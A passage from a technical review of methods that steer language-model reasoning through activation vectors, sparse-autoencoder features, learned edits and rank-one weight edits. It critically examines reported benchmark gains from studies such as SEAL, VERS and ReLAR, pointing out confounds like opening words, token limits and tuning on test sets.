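| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors did better than full training in one of the eight pairs, tied in another, and fell 1.6 to 6.6 points short in the other six. In every pair they recovered at least 80% of the gain. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the reasoning skills were already in the models and that reinforcement learning amplifies them. This conclusion relies on their working assumption that a constant vector can strengthen existing features but can't create new ones.

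Qwen2.5-1.5B can surely solve more grade-school word problems than its starting score of 0.6% suggests. The checker counts an answer only if the model puts it inside a box command, so much of the 73-point gain may come from learning to format the answer. The gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 66.0% and 32.5%, are probably a better guide to how much the reasoning improved.

### How much of the gain is an opening word

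In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at a single layer and repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training step used 2,048 solutions, 16 for each of 128 problems. The procedure weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct solution gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. The procedure then adjusts the vector to make positively weighted solutions more likely and negatively weighted ones less likely.

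The untrained Qwen model averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. Full training raised this to 43.8%, steering vectors at all layers to 42.9%, the best single-layer vector to 40.1%, and a vector at the last layer alone to 29.4%. The Llama model rose from 11.7% to 26.4% with full training and to 24.7% with the best single-layer vector.

Part of this gain comes from picking unlikely tokens less often, not from better mathematics. In these tests the program sampled each token in proportion to its probability, so it sometimes picked unlikely ones. Always taking the most probable token raised the untrained Qwen model's score to 24.8% and the untrained Llama model's to 21.5%. This change alone gives about a third of Qwen's gain from full training and two thirds of Llama's. Training can get the same benefit by concentrating the model's probabilities on fewer tokens.

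The last-layer vector is the easiest to interpret. No later layer processes its output, so the vector never reaches the stored keys and values. It can affect later reasoning only through the text, by raising the scores of some tokens and lowering others. Sinii and colleagues compared the Qwen vector with the direction the model uses to score each token. The closest match was the direction for "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Across 1,000 problems, the largest increases in token probability were also for "To", almost all of them at the first token of the reply.

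A constant vector can have such a local effect because adding the same amount to a token's score changes its probability more when that probability isn't already close to 0 or 1. Suppose the vector adds 1 to the score of "To" before the model converts scores into probabilities. A probability of 30% would rise to about 54%, while a probability of 0.1%, which "To" might have in the middle of an equation, would rise to less than 0.3%.

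To test whether the word itself mattered, Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt. The untrained model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Llama showed the same pattern more weakly, with "Step" as the favored opening. When the program always took the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. The researchers suggest that the vector did worse because it also disturbs later tokens, where another "Step" isn't needed.

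A large part of the last-layer benefit therefore comes from starting the reply in a way that leads into a worked solution. A reply that begins "To find the area, ..." is hard to finish without some working. In Qwen, the word "To" alone accounts for roughly a third of the gain from full reinforcement learning, and a user could type it without training a vector. A researcher who finds that a vector raises scores should check which words it promotes and try those words in the prompt before describing the effect as better reasoning.

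The best single-layer vector gained about 26 points, so the opening word doesn't explain everything. The vector at the next-to-last layer also boosted "To", along with "calculations" (where the model would have written "solution"), line breaks, and the marks that begin a comment in Python. It did most of this through the last layer's MLP and left the pattern of attention nearly unchanged. Vectors in the middle layers often worked better still, but Sinii and colleagues couldn't trace how. They did rule out that an early vector just turns into the later one as it passes through the layers, because by the time its effect reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there.

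Vectors trained on one model sometimes work in a closely related model. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, and the figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 74%. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did with no vectors.

### Computing the edit from the current activation

A constant vector can't adapt to the state of the solution. In 2025, Sinii and colleagues also tried LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to the weight matrices, so its effect on the stream depends on the input. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 85.4% on GSM8K with LoRA, compared with 79.9% with constant vectors. A method that computes each edit from the current activation might do the same without changing the weights.

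Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, treat each edit as a small optimization problem. They first train a classifier f to estimate the probability that an activation comes from a chain of thought instead of a direct answer. During generation, the program looks for the activation h that maximizes

log f(h) − λ · ½‖h − h₀‖²

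where h₀ is the model's own activation. The first term favors activations that the classifier recognizes as step-by-step reasoning. The second penalizes distance from h₀, because an activation far from anything the model normally produces tends to give broken text. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of h given that the model is reasoning is proportional to f(h) times the prior probability of h. The prior here is a bell curve centered on h₀.

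The program starts at h₀ and repeatedly takes a small step up the gradient, with some random noise, until f passes 0.9 or it has taken 200 steps. It does this at every token where f starts below 0.5. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 11.3% to 17.2% in Mistral-7B, from 21.6% to 28.8% in Gemma-7B, from 49.3% to 51.3% in Qwen1.5-4B and from 5.7% to 6.7% in Phi-1.5. Simpler edits at a fixed strength of 1 achieved most of these gains, with the best reaching 15.9%, 26.8%, 51.2% and 6.9% in the same order. Wang, Ma and Xu also varied the strength of one simpler method and report that its best setting still scored lower than the gradient method.

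All these scores are low because the models saw only the question and the word "Answer". The comparison doesn't include prompting the model to reason step by step, which takes far less compute than hundreds of gradient steps. The classifier learned to recognize worked solutions, so maximizing its output makes the model more likely to show its work, but not necessarily to get it right.

Hsu and Yao (2026), in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, train networks to choose the edits. Their system, ReLAR, makes all its changes before the model writes anything. It compresses the last layer's activations into a summary of 256 numbers. One network reads the summary and picks how many edits to make, from none to three. Another picks the direction and size of each. The reward for an edit is

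r = log p(correct answer | after) − log p(correct answer | before) − c

with c = 0.02 as a charge for each step. An edit that doubles the probability of the correct answer earns log 2 − 0.02, or about 0.67. An edit that changes nothing loses 0.02. A further penalty keeps the model's output close to that of the original model.

ReLAR scored 68.5% on GSM8K with Gemma-2B, while the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the edits scored 48.5%. On PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about medical abstracts, the scores were 77.7% and 58.1%, respectively. ReLAR took 0.14 seconds per question, while chain-of-thought reasoning took 9.09 seconds and scored 64.7%.

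The fine-tuned model is a weak comparison on PubMedQA, since Gemma-2B reached 73.5% with only five solved examples in the prompt. The learned direction, the part that most resembles steering, added little. A version that chose only the number of steps scored 66.7% on GSM8K and beat the full system by 42.3% to 41.1% on GSM-Hard, which uses more difficult numbers. Training ReLAR also updates the language model's weights, at a tenth of the base learning rate, so it isn't a pure activation edit.

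Another learned edit is meant to make a model ignore an argument's subject matter when judging whether it is valid. Models tend to accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, and to reject valid arguments with false conclusions. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, paired such syllogisms with abstract versions such as "All X need Y". For each of several middle layers, they then trained a small network, called an Abstractor, to take the ordinary activation and predict one like those the abstract versions produce.

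The training loss has three parts. One rewards a prediction that points in the same direction as an abstract example with the same validity. Another penalizes similarity to an example with the opposite validity, and the last matches the activation's length. During a test, the program runs the model once to compute the predicted activation â, then runs it again on the same prompt and blends â into each token of the syllogism:

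a' = (1 − αₜ) · a + αₜ · â

The strength αₜ rises steadily from zero at the start of the syllogism to its maximum at the end.

Maraia and colleagues score each model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. A model that gets 90% of the first kind and 70% of the second right has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 20 points, so it scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Across six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the average score rose from 58.1% to 97.0%. Fine-tuning averaged 95.9% and chain-of-thought prompting 72.0%. The networks were trained only on English, but the score also rose from 47.8% to 85.6% in six other widely used languages, and from 52.0% to 68.4% in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

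An Abstractor could also have reached 97% by learning to work out the answer itself and write it into the activation, because the training targets depend on whether each syllogism is valid. The 2,780 English examples contain only 24 logical forms, and the researchers balanced the training and test splits by validity without holding out any forms, so an Abstractor could have learned which forms are valid. In all six models, steered accuracy was higher than the model's accuracy on the abstract syllogisms it was supposed to imitate, which fits this explanation. Testing on new forms would help show whether it is right.

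The edit also lowered accuracy outside syllogisms, more on factual subjects such as geography than on abstract algebra and formal logic. Like ReLAR, the Abstractors change how the model processes the prompt and do not edit the sentences of a chain of thought.

### Steering with one learned feature

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the ingredients that a mean difference mixes together. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of features,

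h ≈ b + α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ + ...

where each z is a fixed direction, each α is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the α's to zero for any one activation. Researchers guess what a feature means from the text that activates it, and steer by adding its direction to the stream.

In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for useful features by comparing two versions of the same solution. GPT-4.1 writes one version in words ("simplify each term with the same base") and the other in symbols. The researchers run the model on both, average each feature's activity over the tokens, and rank features by the absolute difference. A feature that responds to commas is about equally active in both versions, so it ranks below features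 for relationships between variables or for numerical expressions. They then pick a feature from the top of the list to steer with.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one feature raised accuracy from 82.7% to 85.7% on GSM8K and from 78.6% to 83.4% on the MathOAI benchmark. Gains were smaller in ordinary instruction-tuned models. On mid-level MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed at 21.5% and Gemma-2-9B fell from 51.1% to 50.6%.

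These gains are uncertain. The GSM8K test used 300 problems, so a three-point gain means nine more correct answers, and the researchers used the same 300 problems to choose features and strengths. They ranked the features using 100 problems from MathOAI, which was also a test set. The autoencoder may also have been unnecessary. Li, Wang and colleagues built a version without one, which averages the activations of the verbal and symbolic solutions and finds the directions along which they differ most. It scored the same 85.7% on GSM8K and did better on the MATH problems, at 82.8% against 79.8%.

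Effects are much larger when the model isn't already reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) edited one feature at only the first token of the reply. They found candidate features by comparing activations under a prompt for a direct answer and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, then steered with each candidate on training problems and kept one that helped. An autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly, so they decoded the features twice, with and without the change, and added only the difference to the original activation. This mostly cancels the reconstruction errors.

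| Model | Direct answer | Direct, steered | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

On GSM8K (results in percent), a single edit recovered most of the benefit of a chain of thought in most models, often with much less text. The 70B model wrote 53 tokens on average, compared with 268 with the step-by-step prompt. The last column is more relevant to improving reasoning already under way. It shows that the same edit added between zero and five points when the model was already prompted to reason. He and colleagues therefore describe the feature as a trigger for reasoning. Its activity peaks at the start of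 the reply and then fades.

They also found that the feature worked better than a mean difference between the two prompts. In Gemma-3-4B, the mean difference reached 16.2%, compared with 74.0% for the feature, though in Llama-3.1-8B it reached 68.4%. Some of this advantage may come from how they chose the feature. They tested many candidate features for their effect on accuracy and kept a good one, but they had only one mean difference, whose strength they tuned.

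Steering gave no consistent benefit on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. He and colleagues think this is because the questions depend little on multi-step reasoning, since chains of thought didn't help either. But with a step-by-step prompt, five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the two Qwen models' responses averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little variation. A token limit of about 512 probably cut off most of these chains before they reached an answer. If so, the GPQA results are weak evidence about the feature.

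### Do these features represent reasoning?

Reasoning text differs from other text in both vocabulary and logic. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparse autoencoders tend to pick up the vocabulary. They start from the penalty that keeps most features at zero, which in a simple case shrinks every feature's activity by a fixed amount and sets any activity below that amount to zero.

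Suppose reasoning adds two things to an activation. One is a cue of size 1 in a single direction, such as the trace of the word "wait". The other is a richer pattern, also of total length 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, with size 0.1 in each. If the penalty reduces the size in every direction by up to 0.2, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and the richer pattern disappears. Real autoencoders are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues use this simplified model only to motivate their experiments.

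For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into the web text. For 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, these insertions alone measurably raised the feature's activity.

Ma and colleagues then put 248 of the remaining features through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Some features responded to openers such as "Let's break down", others to formal phrases such as "We are given". None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test is strict, since a feature fails if Gemini can find a few counterexamples in up to ten rounds. Running it on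 features with an agreed meaning, such as one for French text, would show how strict it is. They also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, none of which would pass alone.

They also steered Gemma-3-12B with each of the three top-ranked features at one layer. On AIME, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. So a feature that separates reasoning from other text doesn't necessarily help the model reason. But the researchers call this a small supplementary experiment, and they tried only one strength, twice the feature's maximum activity. The lowest GPQA score is well below guessing, which suggests that the steering damaged the model's output in general and that a tuned strength might have done better.

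These results don't directly contradict those of He and colleagues, who chose their feature by its effect on accuracy. They also tried to rule out the possibility that the feature was just responding to vocabulary. They asked the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but without calculating anything, and the feature was less active than with a direct-answer prompt. If they measured this at the first token, as in their main experiments, the model hadn't yet written any of those words, so the test shows only that the feature doesn't respond to this request, not how it responds to the words themselves.

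Even a successful edit doesn't show what a feature means. A feature that mainly makes the model write "To" could raise GSM8K scores a great deal, as the last-layer vectors of Sinii and colleagues did. Researchers could usefully apply the same control here by starting an unsteered reply with the steered model's first words and measuring how much of the gain remains.

### Rewriting an explanation of an activation

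All the methods above require the researcher to find examples or features that represent the desired change. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS* (Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer), instead describes the change in writing. The goal is to make a model check its work less often.

The method relies on a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that translate between activations and text. One reads an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it, the last of which predicts what comes next. The other reads the paragraphs and rebuilds the activation. Vitenko trained the pair for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B on roughly 900,000 positions from web and chat text. Finding the steering vector then took a single solution to an AIME problem:

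1. Vitenko located 35 paragraph breaks in the solution where the next paragraph began with a doubt marker such as "Wait" or "But", and had the first model explain the activation at each.
2. In each explanation, he replaced the last paragraph with a fixed text predicting that the solution would simply continue.
3. The second model turned both the original and the edited explanation into activations. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction for each break.
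4. He scaled the 35 directions to equal length and averaged them into one vector, N.

While the model solves a new problem, the program adds N at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

h' = h + α‖h‖N

N has length 1 and the 1.7B model uses α = 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, the edit rotates the activation by 45 degrees. This is a very large change, though it applies only at paragraph breaks.

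On the full GSM8K test, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 points of accuracy. On MATH-500, it wrote 31.3% fewer and lost 3.05 points, exceeding the two-point limit Vitenko had set in advance. The vector also worked in larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion parameters, after he fitted a linear map between their activations and the small model's and tuned the strength. In these larger models, it reduced token use on MATH problems by 30% to 35%. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size, and at full strength the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its solutions.

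The savings are large because many checks are unnecessary. In 1,000 other solutions, the model already had the right answer before 42.6% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt, and the check left that answer unchanged in 97% of those cases. But some checks are useful, including one in the solution that produced N. At one of the 35 breaks, the model has just calculated an area of 624 where the problem gives 288. It begins the next paragraph with "But" and identifies the contradiction. The edit replaces this doubt with an instruction to carry on.

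It isn't clear how much the explanations contribute. The autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly on reasoning text, capturing 30% of their variation compared with 63% on web and chat text. The replacement paragraph is the same at every break, so generic text not derived from any activation might produce a similar vector, but Vitenko did not test this. A vector built by writing doubt into the explanations also failed to make the model doubt more often, although subtracting N did.

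Vitenko tried two methods of applying N only where the coming check would be useless, but neither gave a better balance between accuracy and length than adding the vector at every paragraph break. This was despite a probe he trained to predict at each break whether the model was about to start a check that would turn a wrong answer into a right one, which reached an AUROC of 0.84.

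## Changing how often a model reflects, backtracks or repeats itself

Vitenko's vector makes a model check its work less often, which affects accuracy only indirectly. Other researchers have steered similar habits, such as backtracking or switching to a new approach, partly because habits are easy to label. A paragraph that begins "Wait, let me check" can be labeled as a check whether or not the final answer is right, while DynaSteer needs ten rollouts to label one sentence. Habits also suit a fixed vector better than correctness does, because adding the same vector might make a model less likely to start over on any problem. Whether that helps depends on the model, since one that rechecks everything needs the opposite change from one that never catches its mistakes.

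### Vectors for backtracking and doubt

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared 100 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. They defined six kinds of sentence: restating the task, deducing, bringing in outside knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, and backtracking (dropping the current approach for another).

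The researchers then had GPT-4o label the output of ten open-weight models on 100 tasks. Five of the models were distilled, meaning they had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and five were ordinary models. The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the others, and devoted a larger share of their sentences to backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. Both groups spent similar shares on restating and deducing, so the researchers made no vectors for those two behaviors.

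To build the vectors, they used 500 tasks written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from formal logic to open-ended creative problems, and distilled models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each habit, they averaged the activations over the labeled passages, including the token just before each one, where the model is about to begin. They then subtracted the average over all the data. This is nearly the usual mean difference. Suppose μ⁺ is the average with the habit, μ⁻ the average without it, and p the habit's share of the data. The overall average is then pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻, and

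μ⁺ − [pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻] = (1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The resulting vector points in the same direction as the mean difference but is shorter. The difference in length has no effect here, because Venhoff and colleagues rescaled every vector to the length of the average activation.

The researchers chose which layer to edit with attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate how much each possible edit would change the model's next-token probabilities, without a separate run for each one. The estimated effects peaked in the middle layers, and in the 8B Llama model they used layer 12 for all four habits. They ignored early layers where the vectors mostly matched individual tokens.

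On 50 new tasks, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, adding a vector increased the fraction of tokens devoted to backtracking, uncertainty or testing examples. Subtracting it suppressed or sharply reduced the behavior. The fractions are based on labels applied to the text, so a vector that only made the model write "Wait" more often could also score well. Many of the tasks have no single right answer. The experiment shows that researchers can increase or decrease these behaviors, but it doesn't establish when they should do so.

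### SEAL

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning models check their work and change approach too often. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B attempted MATH-500 problems of the same difficulty, its wrong solutions contained many more reasoning steps than its right ones, and most of the extra steps were checks or changes of approach. Chen and colleagues infer that the extra steps can lead the model astray. That is possible, but a model may also recheck more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, and solutions cut off at the token limit are both long and wrong.

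SEAL (Steerable Reasoning Calibration) builds its vector from the model's own solutions to MATH training problems, 1,000 of them by default:

1. It splits each solution into reasoning steps at the blank lines.
2. It labels each step by keyword. Words such as "Alternatively" mark a transition to another approach, a second list of words marks reflection, and every other step counts as execution, meaning that the model is just getting on with the solution.
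3. It records the activation at each step's blank line, where the model has finished one step and is about to choose the first word of the next.
4. It averages these activations over the execution steps and subtracts the average over the reflection and transition steps. The result is the steering vector S.
5. When the model solves a new problem, SEAL adds αS to the activation at every blank line.

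With the default edit strength of α = 1 and S at its original length, the edit moves the average activation for reflection and transition exactly onto the average for execution. But SEAL applies the edit at every step boundary, including those where the model would have continued with execution anyway, and it pushes those activations past the execution average by the same distance.

Chen and colleagues compared SEAL with a much simpler method that doesn't edit the activations. Before each token is picked, it lowers the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", usually by 3, which divides the odds of each word by about 20. The results below are accuracy in percent, with the average number of tokens in parentheses. LiveCodeBench is a set of 400 Python problems.

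| Model | Test | Unsteered | Word penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 67.0 (4,526) | 76.6 (3,340) | 78.0 (3,154) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 74.1 (2,015) | 78.3 (1,100) | 82.0 (999) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 18.5 (8,205) | 25.8 (7,050) | 28.5 (6,923) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 85.8 (3,389) | 87.4 (2,807) | 89.4 (2,661) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.0 (1,142) | 88.6 (885) | 88.4 (811) |
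| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench | 44.5 (6,856) | 46.3 (6,065) | 51.7 (5,974) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500 | 90.4 (2,113) | 89.4 (1,966) | 91.0 (1,716) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GSM8K | 95.4 (698) | 95.0 (644) | 95.7 (525) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | LiveCodeBench | 62.5 (6,016) | 63.0 (5,847) | 63.5 (5,309) |

SEAL reduced token use in every test, by 11.8% to 50.4%, but its accuracy gains were much less consistent. On MATH-500, the gain shrank as model size increased, from 11.0 points in the smallest model to 3.6 and then 0.6, or three problems out of 500. On the harder problems in that test, the 32B model lost 1.1 points. So for the largest model, SEAL mainly saves tokens, and its accuracy gains come mostly from a small model that wastes many tokens.

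The vector comes from mathematics problems but also worked on programming problems, so it more likely represents a general habit than something specific to correct algebra.

In the 1.5B model, the word penalty gained 9.6 points on MATH-500 and 7.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 11.0 and 10.0 for SEAL, so most of SEAL's gain there doesn't require access to the model's activations. The strongest evidence for steering comes from the 7B model on LiveCodeBench, where SEAL gained 7.2 points and the penalty 1.8. Chen and colleagues found that when they penalized some of the words, the model reflected and switched approach more often in other ways. Steering the activations could reduce this behavior whatever words the model uses for it.

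### When a keyword is a poor label

SEAL treats every paragraph that contains one of its keywords as real reflection or a real change of course. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues tested this assumption on the same 1.5B model in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). They took 541 steps that SEAL's keywords had picked out in solutions to 100 problems. For each step, they had the model write ten new continuations of up to 128 tokens from the text up to that point, and counted how often it reflected or changed course again.

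The model never reproduced the behavior in 292 of the 541 steps (54%), reproduced it one to seven times in 213, and reproduced it at least eight times in only 36. Zhuang and colleagues call a step unstable if the model reproduces the behavior fewer than eight times out of ten, which gives their headline figure of 93.3%. That figure includes the 213 steps where the behavior sometimes recurred. An unstable step isn't necessarily mislabeled, because the model may have done a real check at a point where it would usually have carried on.

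Their explanation for why such steps make a bad vector starts from a simple model of the activation at a labeled step:

h = zδ + μ(c) + ε

Here δ is the direction that all cases of the behavior share, and z is 1 if the model is committed to the behavior at that point and 0 if it isn't. The step's trigger probability p is the chance that z is 1. The term μ(c) covers everything that depends on the context c, such as the topic and how far the solution has got, and ε is random noise. Execution steps have the same form without δ.

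If the context terms have the same average for both kinds of step and the noise averages to zero, then subtracting one kind's average activation from the other's leaves p̄δ, where p̄ is the mean trigger probability. Across the 541 steps, p̄ was 0.167, so the keyword vector contains only about a sixth of the signal it would have if the model were committed every time.

A shorter vector wouldn't matter by itself, because the researchers rescale it to length 1 and choose the strength separately. The problem is that components that don't cancel out pull its direction away from δ. Suppose δ has length 1 and these components together have length 0.3, at right angles to δ. The vector's cosine similarity with δ is then only 0.49 when p̄ = 0.167, compared with 0.95 when p̄ = 0.9.

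The coin flip z is odd in this formula because the activation at the blank line is the same in all ten continuations, so it can't contain a choice that varies between them. It would make more sense for the activation to contain δ in proportion to the probability of the behavior. The average is p̄δ either way, so the argument about dilution still works. That argument is weaker if the activation comes from the first word of the new paragraph and that word is "Wait", because the choice is already settled by then.

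### Filtering out the unstable steps

Zhuang and colleagues therefore build the vector from only the 36 steps where the behavior came back at least eight times out of ten. These steps had a mean trigger probability of about 0.9. They also remove the parts of the vector that relate to the question rather than the behavior, a step they call content projection. To do this, they run the model on the text of each question alone, average the activations, and find the four directions along which these averages vary most across the 100 questions. They then subtract the vector's component along each of the four.

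With the same 1.5B model on MATH-500 and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Average words | Reflection keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60.8% | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | 67.2% | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| SEAL | 73.4% | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| Filter and projection | 78.4% | 1,008 | 10.7 |

Some of these gains may come from finishing before the token limit, since the unsteered model averaged 4,526 tokens on this test in Chen and colleagues' runs. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt shortened the solutions almost as much as SEAL did but gained only half as many points. Still, a single sentence in the prompt removed 38% of the reflection keywords and raised the score by 6.4 points, which is a large effect for such a small change. Zhuang and colleagues take the prompt's weaker result as a sign that reflection is hard to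 control with instructions, but they tried only a few wordings.

Rerunning the test with a limit of 1,024 tokens separated the effects of the two changes. The unsteered model scored 18.2% and SEAL 42.6%. Adding projection alone raised SEAL's score to 44.2%, adding the filter alone raised it to 49.6%, and adding both raised it to 50.4%. Nearly all of the improvement over SEAL therefore comes from the filter. Keeping all 541 steps and weighting each by its trigger probability gained only 2.2 points over SEAL, because the many steps with low probabilities still have a large combined weight.

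A smaller set of steps could also have helped by luck, so they built five vectors, each from 36 randomly chosen steps. These averaged 42.5%, almost exactly SEAL's score with all 541, which rules out set size as the reason for the gain. If the noise is independent from step to step, an average over 36 steps has almost four times as much noise as an average over 541, so the random sets should have made worse vectors. They didn't, so random noise probably wasn't what held SEAL back, which is a problem for the theory.

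The number of examples used to build a vector seems to matter little in Vitenko's study, as in SEAL. He built vectors from 40, 297 or 465 paragraph breaks, and all of them pointed in nearly the same direction. They reduced the average solution from 2,158 tokens to between 1,240 and 1,344, while a random vector of the same size left it at 2,151. His examples should agree with each other more than SEAL's do, because his method writes the same replacement text at every break.

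A more likely problem is the context term μ(c), which the derivation assumes away. Models tend to reflect at hard or uncertain points, while execution steps are mostly routine, so the two groups differ in more than reflection. Averaging over more steps won't remove these other differences. Content projection is meant to fix this, but it removes only information in the question itself, such as its subject, and not information about how badly the solution is going.

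It isn't clear what the filter selects. Zhuang and colleagues trained a probe to tell reflection and transition steps from execution steps. Its average confidence was 0.942 on the most stable steps and 0.721 on the least stable. This fits their account, though each group had only 22 steps and the overall correlation was weak (0.165). Steps where the model reflects nearly every time may instead be ones where it is already stuck in a cycle of rechecking. A vector that points away from such cycles might help more than one that points away from reflection in general. A person could test this by reading the 36 steps.

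There are two smaller reasons to expect less than 78.4% elsewhere. The researchers chose the threshold of eight out of ten by comparing scores on MATH-500, which is also the final test. They also used a strength of −100, which is negative because their vector points toward reflection. This was the largest strength they tried, and accuracy was still rising. SEAL scored 25.8% at −20, 34.8% at −50 and 42.6% at −100. A push of 70 toward reflection reduced accuracy to 3.8%.

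The same vectors worked in two other 1.5B models with the same architecture and similar training data. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning rose from 66.2% to 81.6% and DeepScaleR from 72.6% to 81.2%, again with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

### Moving the edit into the weights

All these methods intervene while the model is running, but changing the weights once can sometimes have the same effect. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into edits to individual model components, without any training. At equal performance on the task, these edits shortened reasoning by 12.2% more than the strongest steering method in the comparison.

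The changes have rank one, which means that they add a matrix of the form uvᵀ to the weights. For any input x, such a matrix contributes

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u

This is a steering vector u with an edit strength of v · x. The direction is fixed, but the strength depends on what the model is computing at that token.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra used an edit of this form to change 0.016% of the weights, which raised the small model's score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues argue that language models will soon optimize neural networks by reasoning directly about the networks' weights.

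Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 7.9% because it loops, repeating the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) also reports that the share of MATH-500 answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. Accuracy rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Astra made no meaningful difference to the mathematical performance of Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops.

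Astra began with ordinary activation steering. It wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text made progress, while the other covered the same material but kept repeating itself. Astra ran the small model on all eight texts, averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference, rescaled to length 1, is the loop direction u.

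It then changed the matrix that each MLP uses to write its output. The fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream is a column w of this matrix. Astra replaced w with

w − 6(u · w)u

Subtracting (u · w)u once would remove the column's component along the loop direction. Subtracting it six times reverses the component and makes it five times as large. For example, a component of 0.5 becomes −2.5, a change of −3. Suppose the neuron's activity is 0.2 in normal reasoning and 0.8 in a loop. The edit then adds −0.6u during normal reasoning and −2.4u during a loop, so the push is four times as strong when the model is looping.

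Astra found this version by trial and error on training problems. Removing the component from every column in layers 15 and 19 raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and subtracting it three times raised accuracy to 48%. The final edit reached 55% by using the factor of six on only the 64 columns in each layer that write most strongly along u in looping text. An edit along a random direction scored 12.5%.

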